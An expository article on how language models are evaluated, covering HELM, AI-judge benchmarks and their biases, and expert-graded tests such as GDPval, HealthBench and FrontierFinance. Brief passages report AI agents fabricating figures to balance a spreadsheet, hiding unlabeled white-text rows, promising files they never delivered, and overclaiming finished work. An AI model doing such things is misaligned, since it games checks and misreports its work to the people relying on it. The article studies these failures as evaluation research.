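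Liang, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the automatic scores and the human ratings were negatively correlated. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same ratings in more detail and reached a milder conclusion. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For relevance on CNN/DailyMail, the tau between the raters and ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, was 0.72, so ROUGE-L was of some use, although it still overrated fine-tuned models. On XSUM, the tau was 0.30 for relevance and −0.27 for faithfulness. Word overlap worked best where the raters judged the reference summaries to be good. A team with good reference summaries can therefore get some value from word overlap, but it needs people to judge whether the references are good.

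Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues also hired freelance writers to produce better summaries and asked raters to compare them with InstructGPT's. Overall, raters chose each about equally often, but individual raters had stable preferences, some for the writers and some for the model. Someone who saw only the overall win rate, near 50%, could have wrongly concluded that raters couldn't tell the difference.

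The other human study tested whether models could write disinformation. In one task, models wrote headlines to support a given belief, and raters judged how well each headline supported it and whether it looked like real news. In the other, models wrote divisive social media posts, and raters judged whether each post addressed the right audience and served its goal. InstructGPT and Anthropic's model wrote effective headlines, but the results for the posts were mixed. No formula could have judged these qualities well. However, the raters only judged whether a text looked suitable for its purpose, and the study didn't test whether it would change anyone's mind.

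### HELM Instruct

HELM's core scenarios barely covered the open-ended requests that people make of chatbots. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Instruct*, tried to evaluate replies to such requests without going back to a single vote. In their example, someone asks how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. One reply suggests washing the shoes or using a deodoriser, and another gives seven detailed tips. A reader might prefer the first because it is short or the second because it is thorough. HELM Instruct therefore scores each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness.

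The marks are absolute ratings, so they can also show how far a model is from perfect. GPT-4's arena score at the time, 1,162, didn't show whether the model made things up 1% of the time or 50%.

Four models answered up to 100 prompts from each of seven datasets. Two groups of paid workers, one from Mechanical Turk and one recruited by the data company Scale AI, marked the replies, as did GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Unlike Chatbot Arena's raters, the workers had to pass a test of 17 examples, but nobody had checked whether they knew the subjects. Two of the 16 Mechanical Turk workers marked each reply for a combined $0.76 before fees, so marking all the replies, at most 2,800, cost no more than about $2,100 before fees.

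GPT-4 came first most often and was strongest on helpfulness and completeness, while Claude had the highest average scores for understandability and harmlessness, a difference that a single overall vote would not have shown.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues compared the judges using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. On individual replies, GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk workers' and 0.56 with the Scale workers'. On average marks for whole datasets, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90, because many disagreements about single replies cancelled out. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for these workers in estimating average quality, but much less reliable for judging a particular reply.

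AI judges' scores can also correlate highly with people's scores while being consistently higher or lower. Both AI judges were harsher than people on conciseness, and they gave most replies full marks for understandability. They were also judging their own replies, which may have biased their scores.

### MedHELM and the move to AI judges

AI judges later became a regular part of HELM. In HELM Lite, most answers were short enough to score by formula, and the team said it still needed better ways to grade open-ended ones. Stanford CRFM's software now includes WildBench, which uses AI judges, and a model also grades one of the seven tests in HELM Arabic.

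MedHELM has the most detailed check of this approach against professionals. Its 37 benchmarks cover work such as writing up patient visits and assigning billing codes, and 29 clinicians reviewed its list of tasks. Thirteen benchmarks require free-text replies, which a "jury" of three AI models marks for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Testing one model costs between $805 and $1,850, including the jury. These are upper estimates that assume replies of the maximum length.

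To validate the jury, 20 practising clinicians marked 56 replies (31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions) by the same criteria. The MedHELM team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when differences between the replies explain nearly all the variation in marks, and close to 0 when the marks depend mostly on who gave them.

| Comparison | Agreement |
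|---|---|
| **AI jury and clinicians** | 0.47 |
| **BERTScore and clinicians** | 0.44 |
| **Clinicians with each other** | 0.43 |
| **ROUGE-L and clinicians** | 0.36 |

The MedHELM team describes this as the jury beating the agreement between clinicians. BERTScore, a formula that compares the meaning of a reply's words with those of a reference answer, beat it too. The clinicians agreed so little that their agreement is an easy standard to meet. The jury also had the advantage of combining three sets of marks, which evens out individual quirks. With only 56 replies, a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 deserves little weight. The study supports using the jury for a rough ranking on these two kinds of task, but it provides little evidence about the other 11 free-text benchmarks, where nobody compared the jury with clinicians.

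### Who pays to keep a benchmark going

Under its maintenance policy of June 2026, HELM no longer publishes new leaderboard results or adds features, but volunteers still fix serious bugs and accept code for notable models and scenarios. According to the policy, tests may stop working when AI companies change their interfaces or withdraw old models. The policy gives no reason for the move to maintenance mode, but it does state that the maintainers lack the time to support research collaborations.

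Paying for test runs is only part of HELM's expense. The 2022 evaluation used $38,001 worth of commercial model access, including $9,337 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. Bommasani and colleagues report that the project also took a team of 50 people for a year. Some of that work is ongoing, because someone has to add new models, repair broken connections and replace tests that have become too easy.

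Free results also bring in no money from the companies that use them, so the support has to come from elsewhere. For the original HELM, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs donated access to their own models, and Google, which had two models in the test, was among the funders. Stanford produced HELM Arabic with the company Arabic.AI, whose LLM-X model came first. That is an obvious conflict of interest, but all the prompts and replies are public, so a sceptic can inspect them and rerun the tests. Arena also has a conflict of interest, because it sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, and nobody can rerun its crowd votes.

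Researchers can rerun a test only if they have access to its items. Of MedHELM's 37 datasets, 14 are private, to protect patients and keep the items out of training data. Researchers could submit a model for the MedHELM team to test on these in a secure system. The leaderboards are no longer getting new results. A hospital that wants to assess a newer model can run the 16 public datasets itself and apply for access to another seven, but it needs the team's help to run the private ones.

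## The case for automated judges

A hospital comparing two new models on 1,000 open-ended requests can have a third model judge the answers for less than $10. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts and took about three to six seconds for each one.

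Human judges cost far more than models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that human experts would need about $82,000 and 100 days to repeat its checks of judges' consistency. The checks cover 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 9,750 pairs, or 19,500 comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. At the prices above, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most expensive of the five, would do the same work for about $140, and in about 26 hours even if it judged the pairs one at a time.

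At that price, a developer can test every intermediate version of a model during training, which would be impractical with a crowd. Other people can also rerun the comparison with the same judge and prompts. Zheng and colleagues list another advantage, that a judge can give reasons for each verdict, which Chatbot Arena votes lack. The reasons may be wrong, though, as when GPT-4 called Vicuna's mistaken paragraph about mortgage rates accurate.

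### The 2023 study

The claim that automated judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other comes from the same paper. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and reasoning. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

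Six models answered the questions, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, then the strongest. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on them. These are the agreement rates for the first question of each conversation:

| | GPT-4 and a human rater | Two human raters | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without ties** | 85% | 81% | 50% |
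| **With ties** | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The results for the follow-up questions were similar. In a random sample of 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4 also agreed with the voters 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them.

An automated judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. If two raters agree 81% of the time, each sometimes departs from the majority view. A judge that always sided with the majority could agree with individual raters up to 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with raters 85% of the time, which is close to that limit and good evidence that it had learned what these raters liked.

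However, many of the comparisons were easy. GPT-4 and the raters agreed about 70% of the time when two models were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger. Leaving out ties also removed more than a third of the comparisons, probably including many of the closest.

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called the judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4's judgements may have included points the raters had missed, or its explanations may just have been persuasive.

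### How a judge-based benchmark works

For the MT-Bench leaderboard, GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10. Two later benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use pairwise comparisons instead. To limit costs, both compare each model with the same baseline model rather than with every other model. For 22 models, this takes 21 sets of comparisons instead of 231.

The evaluator collects the opponent's answers to a list of prompts once. Each new model answers the same prompts, and the judge compares its answers with the opponent's. Because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, the evaluator can ask twice, swapping the order the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge picked the same model's answer both times, and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie. The model's score is its win rate against the opponent.

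AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. It shows the judge each pair of answers in random order, and the judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, which they sorted into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific or needing specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with topics that scored poorly on average, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. A judge model then compared each tested model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. It wrote its own answer to each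 prompt first and compared each pair in both orders, which made 1,000 judgements per model and cost about $20.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's original scores were easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 64.3% against its own normal answers when asked to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

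To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(quality + length + difficulty)

Here "logistic" is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the total into a probability. The difficulty term allows for prompts that suit one model better than the other. The length term is a constant for each model times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, measured in standard deviations. The tanh function levels off, so lengthening an already long answer has little further effect.

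After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a model has a quality term of 0.2, a length constant of 1 and answers one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, which makes the length term 0.76. Ignoring difficulty, the total is 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96, which gives a win rate of 72%. Without the length term, the win rate is 55%.

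Correcting for length could create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak answers short so that the formula would attribute their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the length term slightly closer to zero than the best fit would put it.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and a version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. But Claude 2.1's score still rose from 18.2% to 30.3% when it switched from concise to detailed answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that another model's corrected score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to write. Some of that variation may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

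### Checking the judge against Arena

Each benchmark's developers tested how well it reproduced Arena's ranking. Dubois and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

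Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 leading models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with Arena's English ranking. A tau of 0.80 means the two rankings put 90% of model pairs in the same order. When Li and colleagues applied style control to both rankings and used only Arena's harder prompts, the Spearman correlation rose to 0.99 and the tau to 0.94.

MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena, but because it had only 80 questions, its margins of error were so wide that it could clearly separate just 23% of model pairs. Arena-Hard separated 87%.

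The results also depend on the judge. Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with Arena was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus, and 0.97 with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined. How far a judge-based benchmark can be trusted therefore depends on how well its particular judge has been validated, and the validation has to be repeated when the judge changes.

### What sways a judge

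Lukassen and colleagues measured judges' biases by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers. A judge might have changed its verdict anyway, so they also sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the changes that occurred without any alteration. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed beyond that level:

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
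|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap the two answers** | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| **Pad the worse answer** | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| **Pad the better answer** | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| **Claim that most people prefer the worse answer** | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| **Add an invented citation to the better answer** | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| **Rewrite an answer in an emotional tone** | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Position bias, the best-known weakness of automated judges, has nearly disappeared. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on only 65% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, though the answers in each pair were very similar. Showing each pair in both orders cancels out the remaining bias but doubles the cost.

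Automated judges' preference for longer answers has partly reversed. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The judges from 2026 tend to penalize padding, but this varies between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

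Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical 2026 judge chose it 68 percentage points less often. It is hard to say how much of this is a mistake. One angry rewrite scolds the user for needing help with a simple sum, and many people would mark that down too. The effect of citations is similarly hard to assess, because the citations were fake and some were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the altered answers, so their results show what affects a judge's choice, but not always whether the judge was wrong to be affected.

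Judges may also favour their own answers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than the human raters did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to consider this proof of bias. A proper experiment is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style can also change its quality. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher and Anthropic's models lower than Arena's voters did, and adding Gemini as a second judge reduced the difference. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers about images also tended to score their own answers higher.

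### Repeating the verdict

An evaluator can have a model repeat a judgment at any time, but the verdict won't always be the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models on 50 Arena-Hard prompts, ten times each. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. Its verdict still changed between rounds on 10 of the 50 prompts, although the same model won overall in all ten rounds.

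Automated judges give more consistent verdicts when the question is well defined. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether AI agents that had left a review unfinished admitted it, failed to mention it or claimed to have finished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and a single verdict matched the most common verdict for that case 97.7% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 judges, which repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on ordinary user requests and 97% or more on questions with a definite answer.

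Typed decision models are even more consistent. They are a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Six of the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on user requests, and all eight cost 20 cents or less per 1,000 verdicts. But they changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100 when the order of the answers was switched, so a judge can be very consistent and still be biased by answer order.

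*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) links a judge's consistency across repeated judgments to its agreement with people. Judges contradict themselves most on close pairs, where they are also most likely to disagree with a human rater. If two answers are about equally good, the judge's choice matters little for the ranking. Brocai and Becker therefore argue that neither consistency nor agreement with human raters reliably predicts whether a judge will reproduce the human ranking.

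### The choice of opponent

Using a fixed opponent saves money but can distort the result. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had automated judges compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. They then checked how the models would have ranked with each of the 22 as the only opponent.

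With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings based on a single opponent had an average Kendall's tau of 0.90 (range 0.82 to 0.96) with the judge's own full ranking, but only 0.48 (range 0.32 to 0.58) with Arena's ranking. A tau of 0.48 means that the judge and Arena's voters ordered about 74% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50% for random guessing.

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group, was the worst opponent by both measures. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses doesn't help rank them. A mid-strength opponent beats some models and loses to others, so more of the prompts are useful for ranking. Even with such an opponent, it would take about 1,000 prompts, more than the benchmark has, to tell two models apart when one wins 55% of the prompts that separate them.

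Extra verdicts from the same judge didn't help much either. Comparing every pair of models took about ten times as many verdicts as comparing each model with one opponent, but only raised the average tau with Arena from 0.48 to 0.50. This suggests that most of the gap comes from a consistent difference between the judge and Arena's voters. Part of that difference may come from the questions, since the benchmark uses selected hard and creative prompts while Arena's overall ranking covers everything that users ask.

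These correlations are much lower than those from 2024, but judges have not necessarily got worse. Li and colleagues ranked 20 models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and such large gaps in quality are easy to see. The two studies also used different judges and prompts. Still, a correlation of 0.98 from that group is not a reliable guide for choosing between today's leading models, which differ much less.

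### Right on average, wrong on the item

Automated judges can disagree with people on many individual comparisons even when their overall ranking of models looks good. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined the verdicts of 17 automated judges on 17,325 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The majority of the judges disagreed with the human verdict on about 34% of the comparisons.

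A panel is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes. If 17 judges each matched the human verdict 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would match it about 80% of the time. The actual majority matched it 66% of the time. Some human votes are careless or a matter of taste, so no panel could predict them all. But models trained on similar data also tend to make the same mistakes, and Ba and colleagues found errors even where the judges were unanimous. They built a risk score from signs such as a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped. In the half of the Arena comparisons with the lowest risk scores, the panel still disagreed with the human verdict about 20% of the time.

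A judge can make many such errors and still rank two models correctly, or make fewer and rank them wrongly. Suppose people prefer model A on 60 prompts out of 100 and model B on the other 40:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts where people prefer A but the judge picks B** | 18 | 21 |
| **Prompts where people prefer B but the judge picks A** | 12 | 6 |
| **Agreement with people** | 70% | 73% |
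| **Prompts on which the judge picks A** | 54 | 45 |

Judge 1 is wrong equally often on both kinds of prompt, so it narrows A's lead but still ranks A first. Judge 2 agrees with people more often, but its errors favour B, perhaps because of B's tone, so it ranks B, the weaker model, first. An agreement rate alone can't show whether a ranking is right, so a validation study also needs to check whether the errors favour particular models.

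HELM Instruct showed the same difference between averages and single items. A judge that makes many unbiased errors can still show which of two models is better on average. It would not suit a housing charity that needs to decide which replies are safe to send to tenants, because each error affects a particular tenant.

Averaging also gives little protection when two models are nearly equal. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, analysed 49,938 verdicts by automated judges on Arena conversations. Removing nine of them changed which model came first. They chose the nine with the most influence on the ranking, so random errors would rarely have such an effect.

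### What people still supply

All of these validation studies compare the judge with people. It took the 58 raters to show that GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench resembled human ones, and Dubois and colleagues needed Arena's votes to show that their length correction improved the ranking. They call Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may also pay too much attention to surface features. A judge tuned to match those voters will learn their mistakes along with their preferences. A judge of legal or medical answers has to be compared with experts in those fields instead.

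A good answer also depends on why the person is asking. If a tenant writes "Do I have to move out?", an automated judge has no way to determine whether they hope to stay or want to leave early for a better flat. An evaluator can tell the judge which situation to assume, but then a person has decided what counts as a good answer.

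## The case for expert judges

Judging an answer to a professional question takes knowledge that most people don't have. Supporters of expert judges argue that lay readers often can't see the worst mistakes in such work, so only people in the profession can tell which of two answers is better.

In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether it would be better to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that on either date she would meet the residence rule for a US tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the rule requires sellers to have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Since the agent was right about both dates, Anna would have no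 reason to complain until a delayed sale cost her the tax break. Surge AI sells the services of human experts and benefits from such stories, but anyone can check the tax rule.

Some errors are harder to find because the work looks tidy. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build the large spreadsheets that bankers use to value companies and plan takeovers. One agent needed a table that a single built-in function can produce, but instead it built about 88 hidden, unlabeled rows in white text. Other agents inserted implausible, made-up figures to make a balance sheet balance. A lay reader would see a neat spreadsheet with totals that match.

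A proof may look fine and still divide by a quantity that could be zero, and a legal memo may rely on a ruling that a higher court has overturned. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a formal language, but no program can certify a legal memo or a treatment plan in the same way.

### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

The main attempt to put this argument into practice is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and were chosen because they earn the most in total wages within those sectors and involve mostly computer work.

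People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. They each had at least four years of experience, 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. An average of five people then reviewed each task. The average task takes a professional about 7 hours, though half take 4 hours or less.

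In one task, the model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. It receives a document listing the steps for booking guest accommodation and another with screenshots, and has to turn them into an instruction manual for the other concierges. The manual has to be accurate, easy to follow and professionally branded.

OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used them to compare seven models. A grader from the right occupation saw the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The grader ranked the pieces and explained the ranking in writing. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), graders also had detailed rubrics. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison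 took more than an hour.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 45% of them and score 55%.

An evaluator can also keep Chatbot Arena's format and change only the voters. SciArena, the platform for questions about the scientific literature, launched in 2025 with more than 13,000 votes from 102 researchers. A researcher asks a question, two anonymous models answer it with citations to papers, and the researcher votes for the better answer. SciArena first converts both answers to the same plain format so headings and layout can't decide the vote. This is much quicker than GDPval's method, and the voters know what a good literature review looks like.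 But a researcher who asks a question usually doesn't know the full answer yet, and may not open every cited paper before voting. That may partly explain why the review of 133 SciArena votes still found 9% incorrect.

### What the graders rewarded

GDPval's graders preferred different models for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and led on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, and led on plain text. So an expert's preference, like a crowd's, reflects several qualities. Someone who needs correct calculations and doesn't care about slides could reasonably choose GPT-5, even though Claude scored higher overall.

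Unlike Arena's votes, the graders' written explanations make it possible to partly separate these qualities. The most common reason Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't deliver it, ignored the source data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

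To test how much GPT-5 could gain from better instructions, Patwardhan and colleagues then gave it a prompt telling it to check its work, turn each page into an image and look for layout problems. Previously, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The new prompt removed them all and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points without any change to the model itself. The prompt also asked for correct content, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

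Expert judges are sometimes right to prefer the better-looking output. The golf club asked for a branded manual that was easy to follow, so a concierge who marks down an ugly one is applying the standards of the job. But a lawyer who prefers the better-looking of two contracts and misses a bad clause is making a mistake. Both preferences count equally in the overall win rate.

Some of Claude's lead may also come from how OpenAI ran the comparison. OpenAI used Claude through Anthropic's app, to include a new feature for creating files, and gave its own models a different set of tools. The results therefore reflect each model combined with its tools, which is what a buyer gets, but they are weaker evidence about the models alone.

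A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to assess the work that had lost to a professional's:

| Second expert's opinion of the losing work | Share |
|---|---|
| **Usable, but weaker than the professional's** | about 48% |
| **Not fit for use** | about 26% |
| **Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud** | about 3% |
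| **Better than the professional's** | about 23% |

About half of GPT-5's losses were therefore usable work. GPT-5 has a win rate of 39% in the accompanying cost analysis, so the catastrophic failures were at most 2% of its output. That would be far too many in some occupations. A hospital would learn more from this figure than from the win rate, and OpenAI could only get it by asking the experts a second question.

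### Newer scores

GDPval scores have since risen quickly. In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons with professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI didn't specify in that announcement whether people or a model had graded the work. Either is possible, because OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, though Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. The research organisation Epoch AI, which republishes scores from GDPval's public leaderboard, describes the grading as blind comparison by experts but doesn't list who graded each model. People certainly did the grading behind the 47.6% from 2025, but a model may have done it for the 84.9%, so the difference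 between the two scores is an uncertain measure of progress.

OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists another version, GDPval-AA, among that company's own evaluations. Scores from the two versions should not be mixed.

A model's score also depends on which experts it is compared with. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the 220 public tasks. They compared its work with that of experts working alone and experts using AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the experts using AI only about half as often as it did those working alone, and the experts using AI also finished about 23% faster. The exact ratio is uncertain because an AI judged the comparisons, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32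 used to check it. But the direction is plausible. It matters to employers because many accountants now use AI, and a model that beats an accountant working without AI may still lose to one who uses it.

There is little evidence so far on whether GDPval scores predict how people use a model at work. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Mokski and Sarkar compared 19 kinds of business department and found that those where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of OpenAI's strongest models faster. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 kinds of department, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

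### Writing the standard down first

Experts can also write a scoring rubric before anyone has seen an answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 distinct criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful content. An AI model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total. Because the criteria and their weights reflect the physicians' judgement, the physicians don't have to read each new model's replies. Artificial Analysis now also lists a later version, HealthBench Professional.

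Adding up points can give odd results. Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, and a physician has written three criteria:

| Criterion | Points available | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tells the parent to get medical help urgently** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Asks about other symptoms** | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Explains things calmly and in plain words** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
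| **Score** | 20 | 50% | 50% |

The replies get the same score, but any physician would choose B because a fever in such a young baby can be a sign of a serious infection. The physician could fix this case by raising the first criterion to 20 points or by taking points away from a reply that omits the advice. But they would have to foresee the problem, which a physician comparing the two replies directly doesn't need to do.

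FrontierFinance deals with this using a pass/fail gate. Its 25 tasks include planning a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts, and each has a rubric with up to 140 criteria. Before awarding any points, the grader checks for faults that make the whole spreadsheet useless, such as figures from the wrong year or typed-in numbers where there should be formulas. Under the rubric for buyouts, using the wrong company filing or the wrong period means an automatic zero. After that, the grader deducts more points for errors that take a lot of work to repair than for those someone can fix in a minute.

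Krumdick and colleagues had people grade 10 of the 25 tasks. Finance professionals with two to five years of experience did the same tasks and took 18 hours on average, compared with about an hour or less for the AI agents:

| | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| **Tasks on which it outscored the professional** | – | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
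| **Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to fix** | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The last row shows that for six of Claude's ten spreadsheets, starting again would have been quicker than correcting them. A reader who saw only the 61.8% average in the first row might expect the work to need just some correction.

GPT-5.4 outscored the professional on 3 of these 10 tasks, whereas OpenAI reported that the model won or tied 83.0% of its GDPval comparisons. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the professionals here were volunteers who had agreed not to use the plug-ins they normally rely on. Task length may also explain part of the gap. The finance tasks took people more than twice as long as an average GDPval task, and in the original GDPval results, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and worse as the tasks got longer.

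FrontierFinance also has a weakness in its grading, because a finance expert marked the professionals' spreadsheets while trained data annotators, supervised by an analyst, marked the AI agents' work. The annotators had finance degrees, but their experience was mostly in making templates, and they had seldom built such spreadsheets from scratch. Their marks had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's, so they ranked the work in nearly the same order, but one group could still have been consistently stricter than the other. If they differed by a few points, that would account for much of the 6-point gap between the professionals and GPT-5.4, though not for the 15-point gap with Claude.

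### Rubric or head-to-head comparison

A rubric works better than a comparison when experts know in advance what a good answer must contain. If two AI agents both forgot Anna's deadline, a tax adviser comparing them would still have to pick a winner or call a tie, and the omission would not show in the results. With a rubric that included the deadline, both agents would lose points. A rubric also shows how far the better answer is from good enough, and it can be used to grade people's work in the same way. FrontierFinance's rubrics showed that the professionals built their spreadsheets well but made some crude forecasts, for instance by assuming that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales.

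A rubric also lets a less knowledgeable judge use the expert's knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the spreadsheets using only a general scale from 0 to 100, written by someone without financial expertise, and the correlation between its marks and the human marks was 0.20. With the experts' rubrics, the correlation rose to 0.63, although the model was still too generous to the AI agents.

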